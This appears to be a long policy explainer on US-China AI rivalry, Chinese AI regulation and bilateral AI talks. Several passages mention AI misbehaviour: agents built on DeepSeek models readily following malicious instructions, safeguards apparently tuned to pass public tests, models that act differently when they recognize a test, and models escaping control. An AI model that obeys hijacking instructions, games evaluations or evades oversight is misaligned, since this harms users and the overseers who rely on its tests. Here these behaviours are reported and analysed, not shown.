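Remler sorted the risks by what the technology does and by how it reaches the United States. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, so some of the risks do not depend on any decision in Beijing.

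| Domain | The Communist Party uses AI directly | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic | Better weapons, planning and cyber operations | Hostile states and groups get capable models with weak safeguards |
| Cognitive | Censorship, surveillance and influence campaigns | Foreign users' data is exposed, and party views enter their software |
| Economic-technological | Dominance in strategic industries | Other countries become dependent, and Beijing can exploit it |

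The evidence is strongest on the weak safeguards of Chinese models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as to send phishing emails. On one set of questions about harmful uses of biology, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98 percent to 6 percent after an update, and that of ByteDance's fell from 96 percent to 7 percent. Refusals recovered only after public tests exposed the drop, which suggests that the developers were adding safeguards to improve their scores.

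Remler's claim that party ideology deepens with every new model has less support. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and measured how far their answers reflected party talking points. DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 percent in Chinese, and an updated version four months later scored 25.7 percent. American models scored under 4 percent. The increase is large but comes from two versions of one company's model. Remler gave scores for only one model each from Moonshot and Alibaba, about 25 and 14 percent, which can't show a trend.

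He also considered the objection that a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no data reaches China. He agreed that this removes some risks, but said the model keeps its political slant and remains easy to hijack. The objection still matters for policy, because a hospital that rents access to a model on a Chinese server may need different rules from one that runs the same model on its own computers.

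His six recommendations mostly concern information. He wanted the Commerce Department to publish a report on China's AI industry twice a year and to assess each new Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Three days is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find a well-hidden flaw. The Energy Department would run classified tests, cybersecurity officials would issue alerts, cloud companies would get guidance on testing the models they host, and the State Department would meet a core group of allies every month. Commerce had published three assessments when he wrote in June, and Just Security counted five reports from CAISI by August.

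Remler accused Western AI experts of inflating the risks of American systems while giving Chinese developers "a free pass." He called those who favor working with Beijing on safety "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses the subject. Coefficient Giving paid for his report and also supports much of the research he criticized. His criticism of that research is better evidence of CNAS's independence from this donor than a report that merely emphasized different dangers would be.

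### If one country gets to AGI first

*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes (CNAS, August 2026), covers how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives, in phases that run from neither country having AGI to both having it. The first country to have AGI could gain a great deal of influence, but its AGI would also become a target.

Stokes thought the trailing country, which he called the "laggard state," might try to steal or sabotage the technology. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted his view that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Stokes also considered bombing the data centers, possibly before the rival had finished. The United States leads by months, but he thought China might achieve a surprise breakthrough, perhaps helped by its strength in robotics. He wanted American agencies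 to work out which facilities they would attack, which weapons they would use, and what intelligence they would need to justify an attack.

Stokes called for planning, though headlines about strikes made this sound like a recommendation to bomb China. The French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* says he described strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, replied that attacking data centers because of what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness."

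The difficulty of verifying AGI supports Hartung's view. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but experts do not agree on what counts as AGI, and a rival's best model may be secret. A president could therefore order an attack based on a guess. The United States is also ahead, so the laggard's reasons for sabotage currently apply to China, a worry that Eric Schmidt and his co-authors had raised in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A larger American lead could increase the risk of a Chinese attack even as it makes the United States safer from Chinese AI.

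### Is it a race?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Such talk makes caution and cooperation look like ways to lose. If it leads to a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and rivalry between states may turn into conflict. They also worried about the power a winner would hold.

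Later critics have described how this could happen with AGI. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a scenario in which each government knows the technology is unsafe but releases an unfinished system because it is more afraid of the other getting it first. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalating competition over chips, in which China responds to added US controls by looking for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly around Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames think tanks as well as officials for a zero-sum view of AI that has impeded international work on safety.

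Paul Scharre of CNAS shared the worry about safety but argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term. Scholars use it for rivals whose military spending or arsenals grow unusually fast in response to each other, and spending on military AI was too small to fit that definition. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. The distinction matters because limiting the number of weapons, the usual remedy for an arms race, would do little to stop a country from putting untested software into the weapons it already has.

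Colin Kahl objected to a different part of the metaphor, arguing in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are on different paths and that there is no single finish line. A similar comparison on Chan and Edelman's podcast puts American companies ahead in large models and agents and Chinese companies ahead in AI for physical machines. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to gain a big enough lead to dominate unless AI begins to improve itself much faster than people can improve it.

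The usual reply is that restraint by one side would be unsafe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, that the greatest danger is a close race, in which neither side dares to slow down, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. Drexel likewise wrote that the competition was already underway and that nobody had a better feasible alternative. Sarah Kreps went further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection of papers, arguing that faster development could help stability.

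Whether a government should hurry depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. RAND researchers built a mathematical model of the debate that weighs the benefits of being first against the risks. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose rushing raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, but also raises the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone from 5 to 20 percent. Say coming first is worth 1 and a disaster 0.

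If coming second is also worth 0, caution is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and rushing is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the government should rush. If coming second is worth 0.6, caution is worth 0.76 and rushing about 0.74, so the government should be careful. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases. Writers who describe defeat as the end of freedom are therefore also arguing for taking bigger risks, whether or not they intend to.

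### What evidence could settle

Chinese labs are competing to build AGI, but the Chinese government does not seem to have organized its policy around it. The Wire China found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and Chan testified that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. Remler noted, however, that DeepSeek's chief executive has dedicated the lab to AGI, and that Moonshot and Zhipu have a similar vision. A sudden concentration of chips and money in one project would be a sign that government policy had changed, though Beijing might try to hide it.

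Evidence can also show whether the controls slow China down, although not exactly by how much. Complaints from Chinese executives are useful because executives have little reason to exaggerate their weakness to investors. But nobody can observe how good DeepSeek's models would be without the controls, and smuggling, rented chips and distillation make the effect harder to estimate. The H200 sales could help, because if labs that buy the chips improve faster than similar labs that don't, a shortage of compute was probably holding them back.

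Beijing's national AI plan dates from 2017, so the claim that the 2022 controls created China's drive for self-reliance is too strong. The controls may still have sped it up, and comparing spending on Chinese chip factories before and after 2022 could help show whether they did.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives developers time for safety is testable too. Researchers could compare how long American companies test their models when Chinese rivals are far behind and when they are close behind. If the testing time barely changes, the lead is not adding much safety, perhaps because the companies are mainly racing one another.

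It is much harder to learn whether Beijing would match American restraint. Chinese officials' statements are weak evidence, because a government would promise to cooperate whether or not it meant to. A small, reversible step that each side could verify would reveal more than statements do, and would require less sacrifice than a general pause.

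## What has the Carnegie Endowment learned about how China governs AI?

Americans who argue about racing China often have to guess what Chinese leaders think of AI's dangers. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have looked for better evidence in the rules Beijing imposes on its own companies. They found that the rules are detailed and that companies change their products to comply, but most requirements concern the content AI produces and spreads. Since about 2020, worry about losing control of AI has spread from Chinese scientists into party documents, though what the government has done about it is harder to establish.

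### Who does the research

Carnegie's China AI Initiative is part of two larger programs. The Technology and International Affairs Program works on the risks of new technology, including AI, cyberattacks and biotechnology, and the Asia Program covers security and governance in the region. Scott Singer, from the technology program, and Matt Sheehan, from the Asia Program, co-direct the initiative. Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* lists ten people, but four are visiting or nonresident and two help run other parts of Carnegie.

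Sheehan came to the subject through journalism, unlike the former officials who lead many think-tank programs. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, reads and speaks Mandarin, and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, another think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*.

The initiative's researchers read draft rules, technical standards and state newspapers in Chinese, and do fieldwork, talking to people who help write the rules or have to follow them. They also work with data that others can use. In his April testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan used a chart from a 2025 study by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang to show how many of the researchers who take part in the top AI conferences are Chinese, as many as half at one conference in 2022.

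### Three rules and a registry

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, started from the finished rules and worked backward. He broke each one into its terms and requirements, then looked for where they had come from. Three rules mattered most:

| Subject | Dates | Original worry | Some requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Signed December 2021 | Apps were choosing the news | Promote approved content, and let users turn recommendations off |
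| "Deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound or video made or altered by AI | Signed November 2022 | Deepfakes | Label content that might mislead people, and register users' real names |
| Generative AI | Draft April 2023, final version July 2023 | Chatbots like ChatGPT | In the draft, "true and accurate" training data and answers |

All three use the same algorithm registry. A developer whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people has to file a security self-assessment and information about its training data. The public sees only part of the filing. Some companies have had to file more than five times for a single app.

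Officials can add requirements to the registry without building a new system each time, and they have made it much stricter. It began as a record of which algorithms existed, but by 2023 regulators were refusing to accept filings for chatbots until they were satisfied with the models, which made registration work more like a license. A draft standard from October 2023 required that less than 4 percent of the material in each set of training data be objectionable, and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers on sensitive subjects such as politics be acceptable.

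### The four layers

Sheehan described a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Something changes in the world, such as a new technology or a scandal, and creates a problem.
2. Xi Jinping's views and Communist Party ideology determine how officials understand it.
3. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
4. Ministries and party bodies draft a rule and bargain over it.

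A proposal can move back and forth between layers. In 2023 Sheehan thought most of the work on AI happened in the third and fourth. Xi had said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had shaped the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party's internet regulator, wrote the drafts.

### From a news app to delivery riders

China's rule on recommendation algorithms began with a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Toutiao gave each reader a personal stream of stories, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its readers values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper,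 answered that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. An algorithm was now choosing which stories to feature, a decision for which the party had always been able to hold a person responsible.

The authorities began by punishing Toutiao. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks, and Zhang apologized. The CAC then tried to learn how the technology worked. In 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, where companies and academics drafted standards and a self-discipline pledge. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on a long list of subjects that needed regulation.

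By then journalists had raised a different problem. That September the magazine *Renwu* had described how food-delivery apps set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, sometimes fatally. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a national outcry. The CAC's draft rule, published in August 2021, included protection for workers whose schedules and pay were set by algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason for including it.

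The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule. It sends the draft around its own bureaus and then to other ministries, asks for public comments, and consults the ministries again. Other agencies often sign the final version and may add provisions. China's antitrust agency signed this rule, which probably explains a late provision against using algorithms for monopolistic practices. The rule took effect on March 1, 2022.

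The delivery companies responded. An engineering manager told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan, one of the two main companies, claimed its system now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not try to measure whether riders were better off, and anecdotes suggested the work was still grueling. The state was willing to act on riders' complaints but not to let them organize, and police had often detained the leaders of their strikes.

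This is the best-documented case in the paper, because people involved in the drafting explained what had influenced them. Sheehan was less certain about the origin of the registry, which may have come from a Chinese law professor's 2016 proposal or from a directory of algorithms in New York City. He also couldn't establish how the term "deep synthesis" got into the second rule. The technology company Tencent had promoted it in 2020 as a less negative term than "deepfake". If Tencent hoped for lighter regulation, the plan partly backfired, because the new term covered far more than face swaps.

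### What Chinese scientists and leaders said about safety

These early rules had little to do with catastrophic risk. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, collected the evidence that concern about it was growing anyway:

- In 2021 Wen Gao, a scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe without strong countermeasures.
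- That September an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI must always remain under human control.
- In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that mentioned human extinction. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase about human control the same month.
- In May 2024 the developer Zhipu signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
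- In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years, called for a system to oversee AI safety.

The scientists' views matter because Chinese academics often influence policy more than American academics do. But Sheehan concluded that outsiders could not yet say which AI risks party leaders meant in the plenum document or what they would do about them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in earlier AI rules it had mostly referred to politically sensitive content. In the plenum document, the sentence on AI comes after items on food, drugs and biological hazards, which suggests that the leaders had large accidents in mind. An official explanation then listed jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* discussed the dangers of large models.

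He also noted that Chinese companies had published little safety research, and that party leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States. When Colville (2024) asked him in an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, how well senior leaders understood AI, he replied, "we don't really know."

### What later work changed

Sheehan wanted his model to predict new rules as well as explain old ones, so it is fair to judge the model by its forecasts. In 2023 he thought a draft of a national AI law could appear that year or the next. By September 2024 he expected to wait at least two more years. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reported that the government had delayed the law and was making small changes to existing rules.

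He had also expected the science ministry to gain influence, but the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, gained more. It was not among the main regulators in his 2023 paper, but that same month it was the second signatory of the final generative AI rule, after the CAC. Scholars and companies had objected to the strict draft, and the final version was much looser.

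Singer and Sheehan added a broader explanation of why the rules become stricter or looser. When Chinese leaders feel behind in technology, they loosen controls to help companies grow, and when they feel strong, they tighten them. Regulation was light from 2017 to early 2020. A crackdown followed, until ChatGPT and a weak economy made the government more lenient in late 2022. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the government's confidence, but the economy was still weak.

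Technological confidence and economic growth seem to have pointed in different directions before, although the authors thought this was the first time. By their own account, the economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year from 2017 to early 2020 while leaders felt behind in AI, and the rules were loose. Confidence may therefore matter more than growth. Later events fit this reading. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) described new requirements to label AI content, strict rules for companion chatbots and the beginnings of safeguards for AI agents. But regulators might have introduced these measures in any economy because the products had become popular.

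Evidence of Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk has also grown. Sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments around the start of 2025, and Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. According to a count by the research group Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column, China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. However, in a DigiChina *Forum* discussion of Xi's message, one expert thought that China's leaders cared more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI. If they don't expect AGI soon, they have less reason to prepare for losing control of it.

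In 2024 Sheehan said that a Chinese counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes would be an especially strong sign of official concern. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, describes itself as one. But a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper described it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, with no apparent capacity to test frontier models independently. Without that capacity, its launch is not convincing evidence of official concern.

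Jobs have also become a bigger concern. Sheehan wrote in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment had risen sharply over two years and that the party now worried about the fear itself.

### How can an outsider tell what is sincere?

Carnegie's work suggests asking who a statement is for and what it makes anyone do. The table applies both questions to five cases.

| Case | Main audience | What it requires |
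|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, which China signed in 2023 | Foreign governments | Nothing new |
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Chinese officials | An oversight system, not yet defined |
| Sixteen companies' commitments, around early 2025 | Chinese industry and government | Voluntary safeguards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Foreign governments and experts | No testing of models |
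| Registration of chatbots | Chinese companies | Approval before release, mainly based on content |

The most demanding of these measures covers content, while those on catastrophic risk are vague or voluntary. The lapses in Chinese models' biology safeguards that Daniel Remler cited fit this pattern, since they happened despite some of the world's most detailed AI rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful. The institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, cites a speech that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave at the World Economic Forum about "reckless competition" among countries. By the standard above, the speech is weak evidence, since Ding was addressing foreigners and committed China to very little.

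A statement to foreigners can still mean something if officials have said the same thing at home. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that Xi told his hosts in Washington that September that AI must stay under human control. The science ministry's committee had used almost the same words in a domestic document five years earlier. This shows that the principle wasn't invented for the visit, though not that China will act on it.

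Hostile statements should be read with the same caution. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as "fearmongering". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the English-language state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) pointed out that Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and criticized the Communist Party, and that the official replies mostly addressed those points. Chinese business and technology media covered the proposal fairly factually. Many experts doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan wouldn't work, but Sheehan and Zhuang described this as skepticism rather than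 rejection.

The article's most hopeful evidence, which is also the hardest to check, comes from conversations in which some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried and interested in a slower pace. The article doesn't name these people, and those who talk to American researchers about safety may be more worried than their colleagues. There is some independent support in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, where Fu (2025) found doubts about AI, including its safety, among Chinese officials, scientists and journalists.

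Sheehan has corrected at least one of his views through fieldwork. Before attending the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he thought the CAC had become more relaxed because the text of the generative AI rule had been softened. Entrepreneurs there told him that regulators were still constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable every week, or even every day. The organizers had wanted to show foreigners that China was responsible, but the entrepreneurs' complaints were more informative.

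Sheehan thinks that talks between governments can serve the same purpose. An hour of detailed questions often reveals whether anybody has worked on a risk that an official claims to take seriously. Such questions are a good test of knowledge, but he acknowledged that they are a weaker test of intentions, because a government can send well-informed people and still ignore their advice.

### Two errors, and the sceptics' answer

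In 2023 Sheehan warned against dismissing Chinese rules as meaningless on the grounds that the party can ignore them whenever it likes. He also warned against using them as a political prop, as he thought Senator Chuck Schumer had done by saying that China might "write the rules of the road" for AI. Both mistakes lead people to overlook the rules themselves, which affect the products China exports. Other governments could also learn from the rules which methods work, and a democracy could use a registry, for example, without using it for censorship.

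Sceptics can fairly dispute part of this. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators write many requirements and enforce them selectively, so the text of a rule is a poor guide to what will happen. He also said the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. According to an article in Lawfare, courts, journalists and local groups help shape American AI policy, while people in China have little say. The *Renwu* case shows that public anger can change a Chinese rule, but only when the party is willing to listen. If the government itself ordered a dangerous AI project, the rules Sheehan studied would probably not stop it.

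The second mistake is hard to avoid, even for a specialist. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a commentary by Sheehan on President Trump's AI order, with the summary that Beijing regulated AI and then Chinese AI companies took off. That is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation kills innovation. But Singer and Sheehan had shown a year earlier that Beijing loosened its strictest draft before DeepSeek's success, so an opponent of regulation could cite the same history.

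## What international arrangements do they propose, and what have unofficial talks with China achieved?

Proposals for governing AI internationally range from a world agency with inspectors to a hotline between two governments. They differ most in how many governments have to agree. On security questions, the ideas that require only the United States and China to agree have made the most progress. In 2024 the two presidents stated that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Members of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had suggested both ideas, but it is much harder to establish that their suggestions led to either outcome.

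### Five designs

| Design | What it would do | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set safety rules and send inspectors | Nearly every government with advanced AI | Models are easy to copy and hide, and companies own most of them |
| Scientific panel | Report regularly on the evidence about risks | Governments that recognize the panel | It can't make anybody act |
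| Network of government testing institutes | Develop tests together and compare results | Member governments, and developers who provide models | China has no obvious institute to send |
| Narrow agreement between leading powers | Limit or report a few specific dangers | The United States and China | It lasts only while both find it useful |
| Overlapping bodies, or a "regime complex" | Handle each problem in a different forum | The members of each body | Some problems fall between forums |

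The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs. At a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva, where the IAEA's head spoke, R. David Edelman of Brookings heard a delegate call for a similar agency for AI. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said the idea had "great clarity" and that countries with few resources wanted more say in rules that others now make for them. But he doubted that one organization could handle all these concerns. Governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and international organizations may be slower still. AI also comes mainly from private companies, and intergovernmental bodies usually exclude companies and civil society.

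Nuclear inspections also took time to establish. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty under which most countries accept its inspections did not take effect until 1970. Its inspectors can weigh uranium, but weighing would not help them track an AI model, which a developer can copy to another data center. An AI agency might have to monitor large data centers instead, and the United States would have to give it access, which looks unlikely for now. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

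Governments would give up much less by creating a scientific panel, so it is easier to set up, but they can also ignore it more easily. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper suggested that the UN lead broad assessments that many governments could accept, while independent scientists report faster on advanced AI. Separate, faster reports make sense because a text that needs approval from most of the world's governments can be out of date before it appears. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but both cover only civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons.

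Rivals can still use the same evidence. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected Chinese think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that AI's abilities were advancing rapidly. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported this in aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety.

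Government testing institutes such as CAISI could do more technical work together. Before their international network first met in November 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS advised the members to decide on their goals, how they would work together, and where the network would fit among other bodies. China was not a founding member, and its AI safety association has no apparent capacity to test frontier models, so American testers would have no clear Chinese counterpart to contact.

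Speaking at Brookings on October 6, 2026, Carnegie's Matt Sheehan favored technical exchanges with China. He suggested comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and ways to build secure test environments. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which has an interest in making talks look promising, but the article also quoted skeptics.

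One of them was James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China. He said arms control was not a suitable model. The two governments see the risks differently, and nobody has the data needed for such negotiations. Lewis preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which each side starts by discussing a few incidents, perhaps only ones that are already public.

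Some Chinese scholars also want a narrow agreement, with conditions. Aisafetychina reported that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the exchange to be reciprocal, since China would not accept a compliance system defined by Washington alone. She also insisted that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers, a condition that is hard for any agreement between two governments to meet unless others can join later.

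Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of Carnegie expected a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge. Edelman likewise favored "interlocking" levels of governance over a single authority. Nobody has to agree to the whole arrangement, so the proposal is partly a forecast of what governments will end up with anyway. The arrangement suits a technology with many uses, but if an AI agent escaped and crossed several borders, each body might assume another was dealing with it.

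### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue works

In July 2019, Tsinghua's center held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards, Brookings approached the center's chair, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, about a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October, as Xiao said at a Brookings event in January 2025.

On the American side, Chris Meserole wanted a channel of communication to keep misunderstandings from feeding an arms race. He also thought it made sense to start with two countries, because useful nuclear norms had begun between the two superpowers and then spread.

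By the time of the event, the teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl had led the American delegation for about two years. It included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming program at the Hoover Institution. On the Chinese side, Xiao could draw on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attended every round. They included Dong Ting, who works on technology and security at the Tsinghua center, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai.

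The money came from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Neither is an AI company or an arms maker, but Minderoo's founder, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, has strong opinions about AI. He told the 2025 audience that it could be far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. They exchanged written memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. Those memos showed that experts on each side understood the failures. This weakened the argument that the other country would rush unsafe systems into service anyway, although the memos were not evidence that Chinese generals had read them.

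Schneider introduced scenarios, at first short hypotheticals and later full games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one type of scenario, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players have to stop the fighting from escalating. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides also took turns writing them, and their choices showed what each feared most. Lu remembered that almost all the players repeatedly brought up the need for a human in the loop.

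The teams' main publication is a glossary, which appeared in August 2024. They had discussed its first six terms in Munich that February:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction.

For each term, they set out and compared the definitions that the two governments had published, without trying to negotiate common ones. These comparisons matter for any later agreement. If one government defines autonomous weapons very narrowly, a joint promise not to use them would restrict it very little, and the other side should know that before signing. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

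Participants in the dialogue also differed over AGI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more doubtful about when it would arrive, or whether it would. Dong offered two explanations: Chinese thinkers treat intelligence as something people accumulate through experience and never complete, and Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications. Neither explanation fits DeepSeek, whose head has dedicated the lab to AGI.

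Xiao believed the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts. But she admitted that political tension had limited its progress and that each new set of sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

### What the governments did, from 2023 to the summer of 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety, while China's state news agency mentioned only that there would be a dialogue. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written soon afterwards, warned that the two governments had not agreed on what problem they were discussing. It advised them to pick a few specific subjects and leave out chip controls and Chinese surveillance, which would only produce arguments. It proposed, as an early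 success, a common understanding that only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the Biden administration's only official AI dialogue with China, which Hass later called "shambolic". He said that the diplomats had not prepared properly and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. The roadmap had warned against almost exactly these problems.

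In Lima that November, however, Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina described this as a product of the May talks. The statement includes no way to check that either side complies, and it leaves open how much AI may do in warning systems and planning before a leader decides. Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua center, has suggested adding detailed rules for those earlier stages and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

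The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

In July, former American officials argued that Washington had its own reasons to take part in the talks. Even without an agreement, they could show Washington how far China had advanced and which dangers worried Beijing, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

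### What has happened since September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, and their teams discussed AI during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", diplomatic wording that usually signals polite disagreement. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite American accusations of AI theft. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

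Xi visited Washington that week, and the governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a notification would contain.

The two sides also used different names for AI. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". The difference may be harmless, but it isn't reassuring when officials have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

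The social-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), which is linked to Chinese state television, was more specific about the next session, due in November. Its commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report one. It explicitly mentioned models that escape and called for other countries to have a say as well.

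On November 10, Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

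He described the agreement in one sentence as meaning that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another as meaning that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would be stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The second would let a general order an offensive and leave the individual strikes to machines.

China's public position was more general. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

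It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Gilad Abiri's article proposed that the governments talk next about what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

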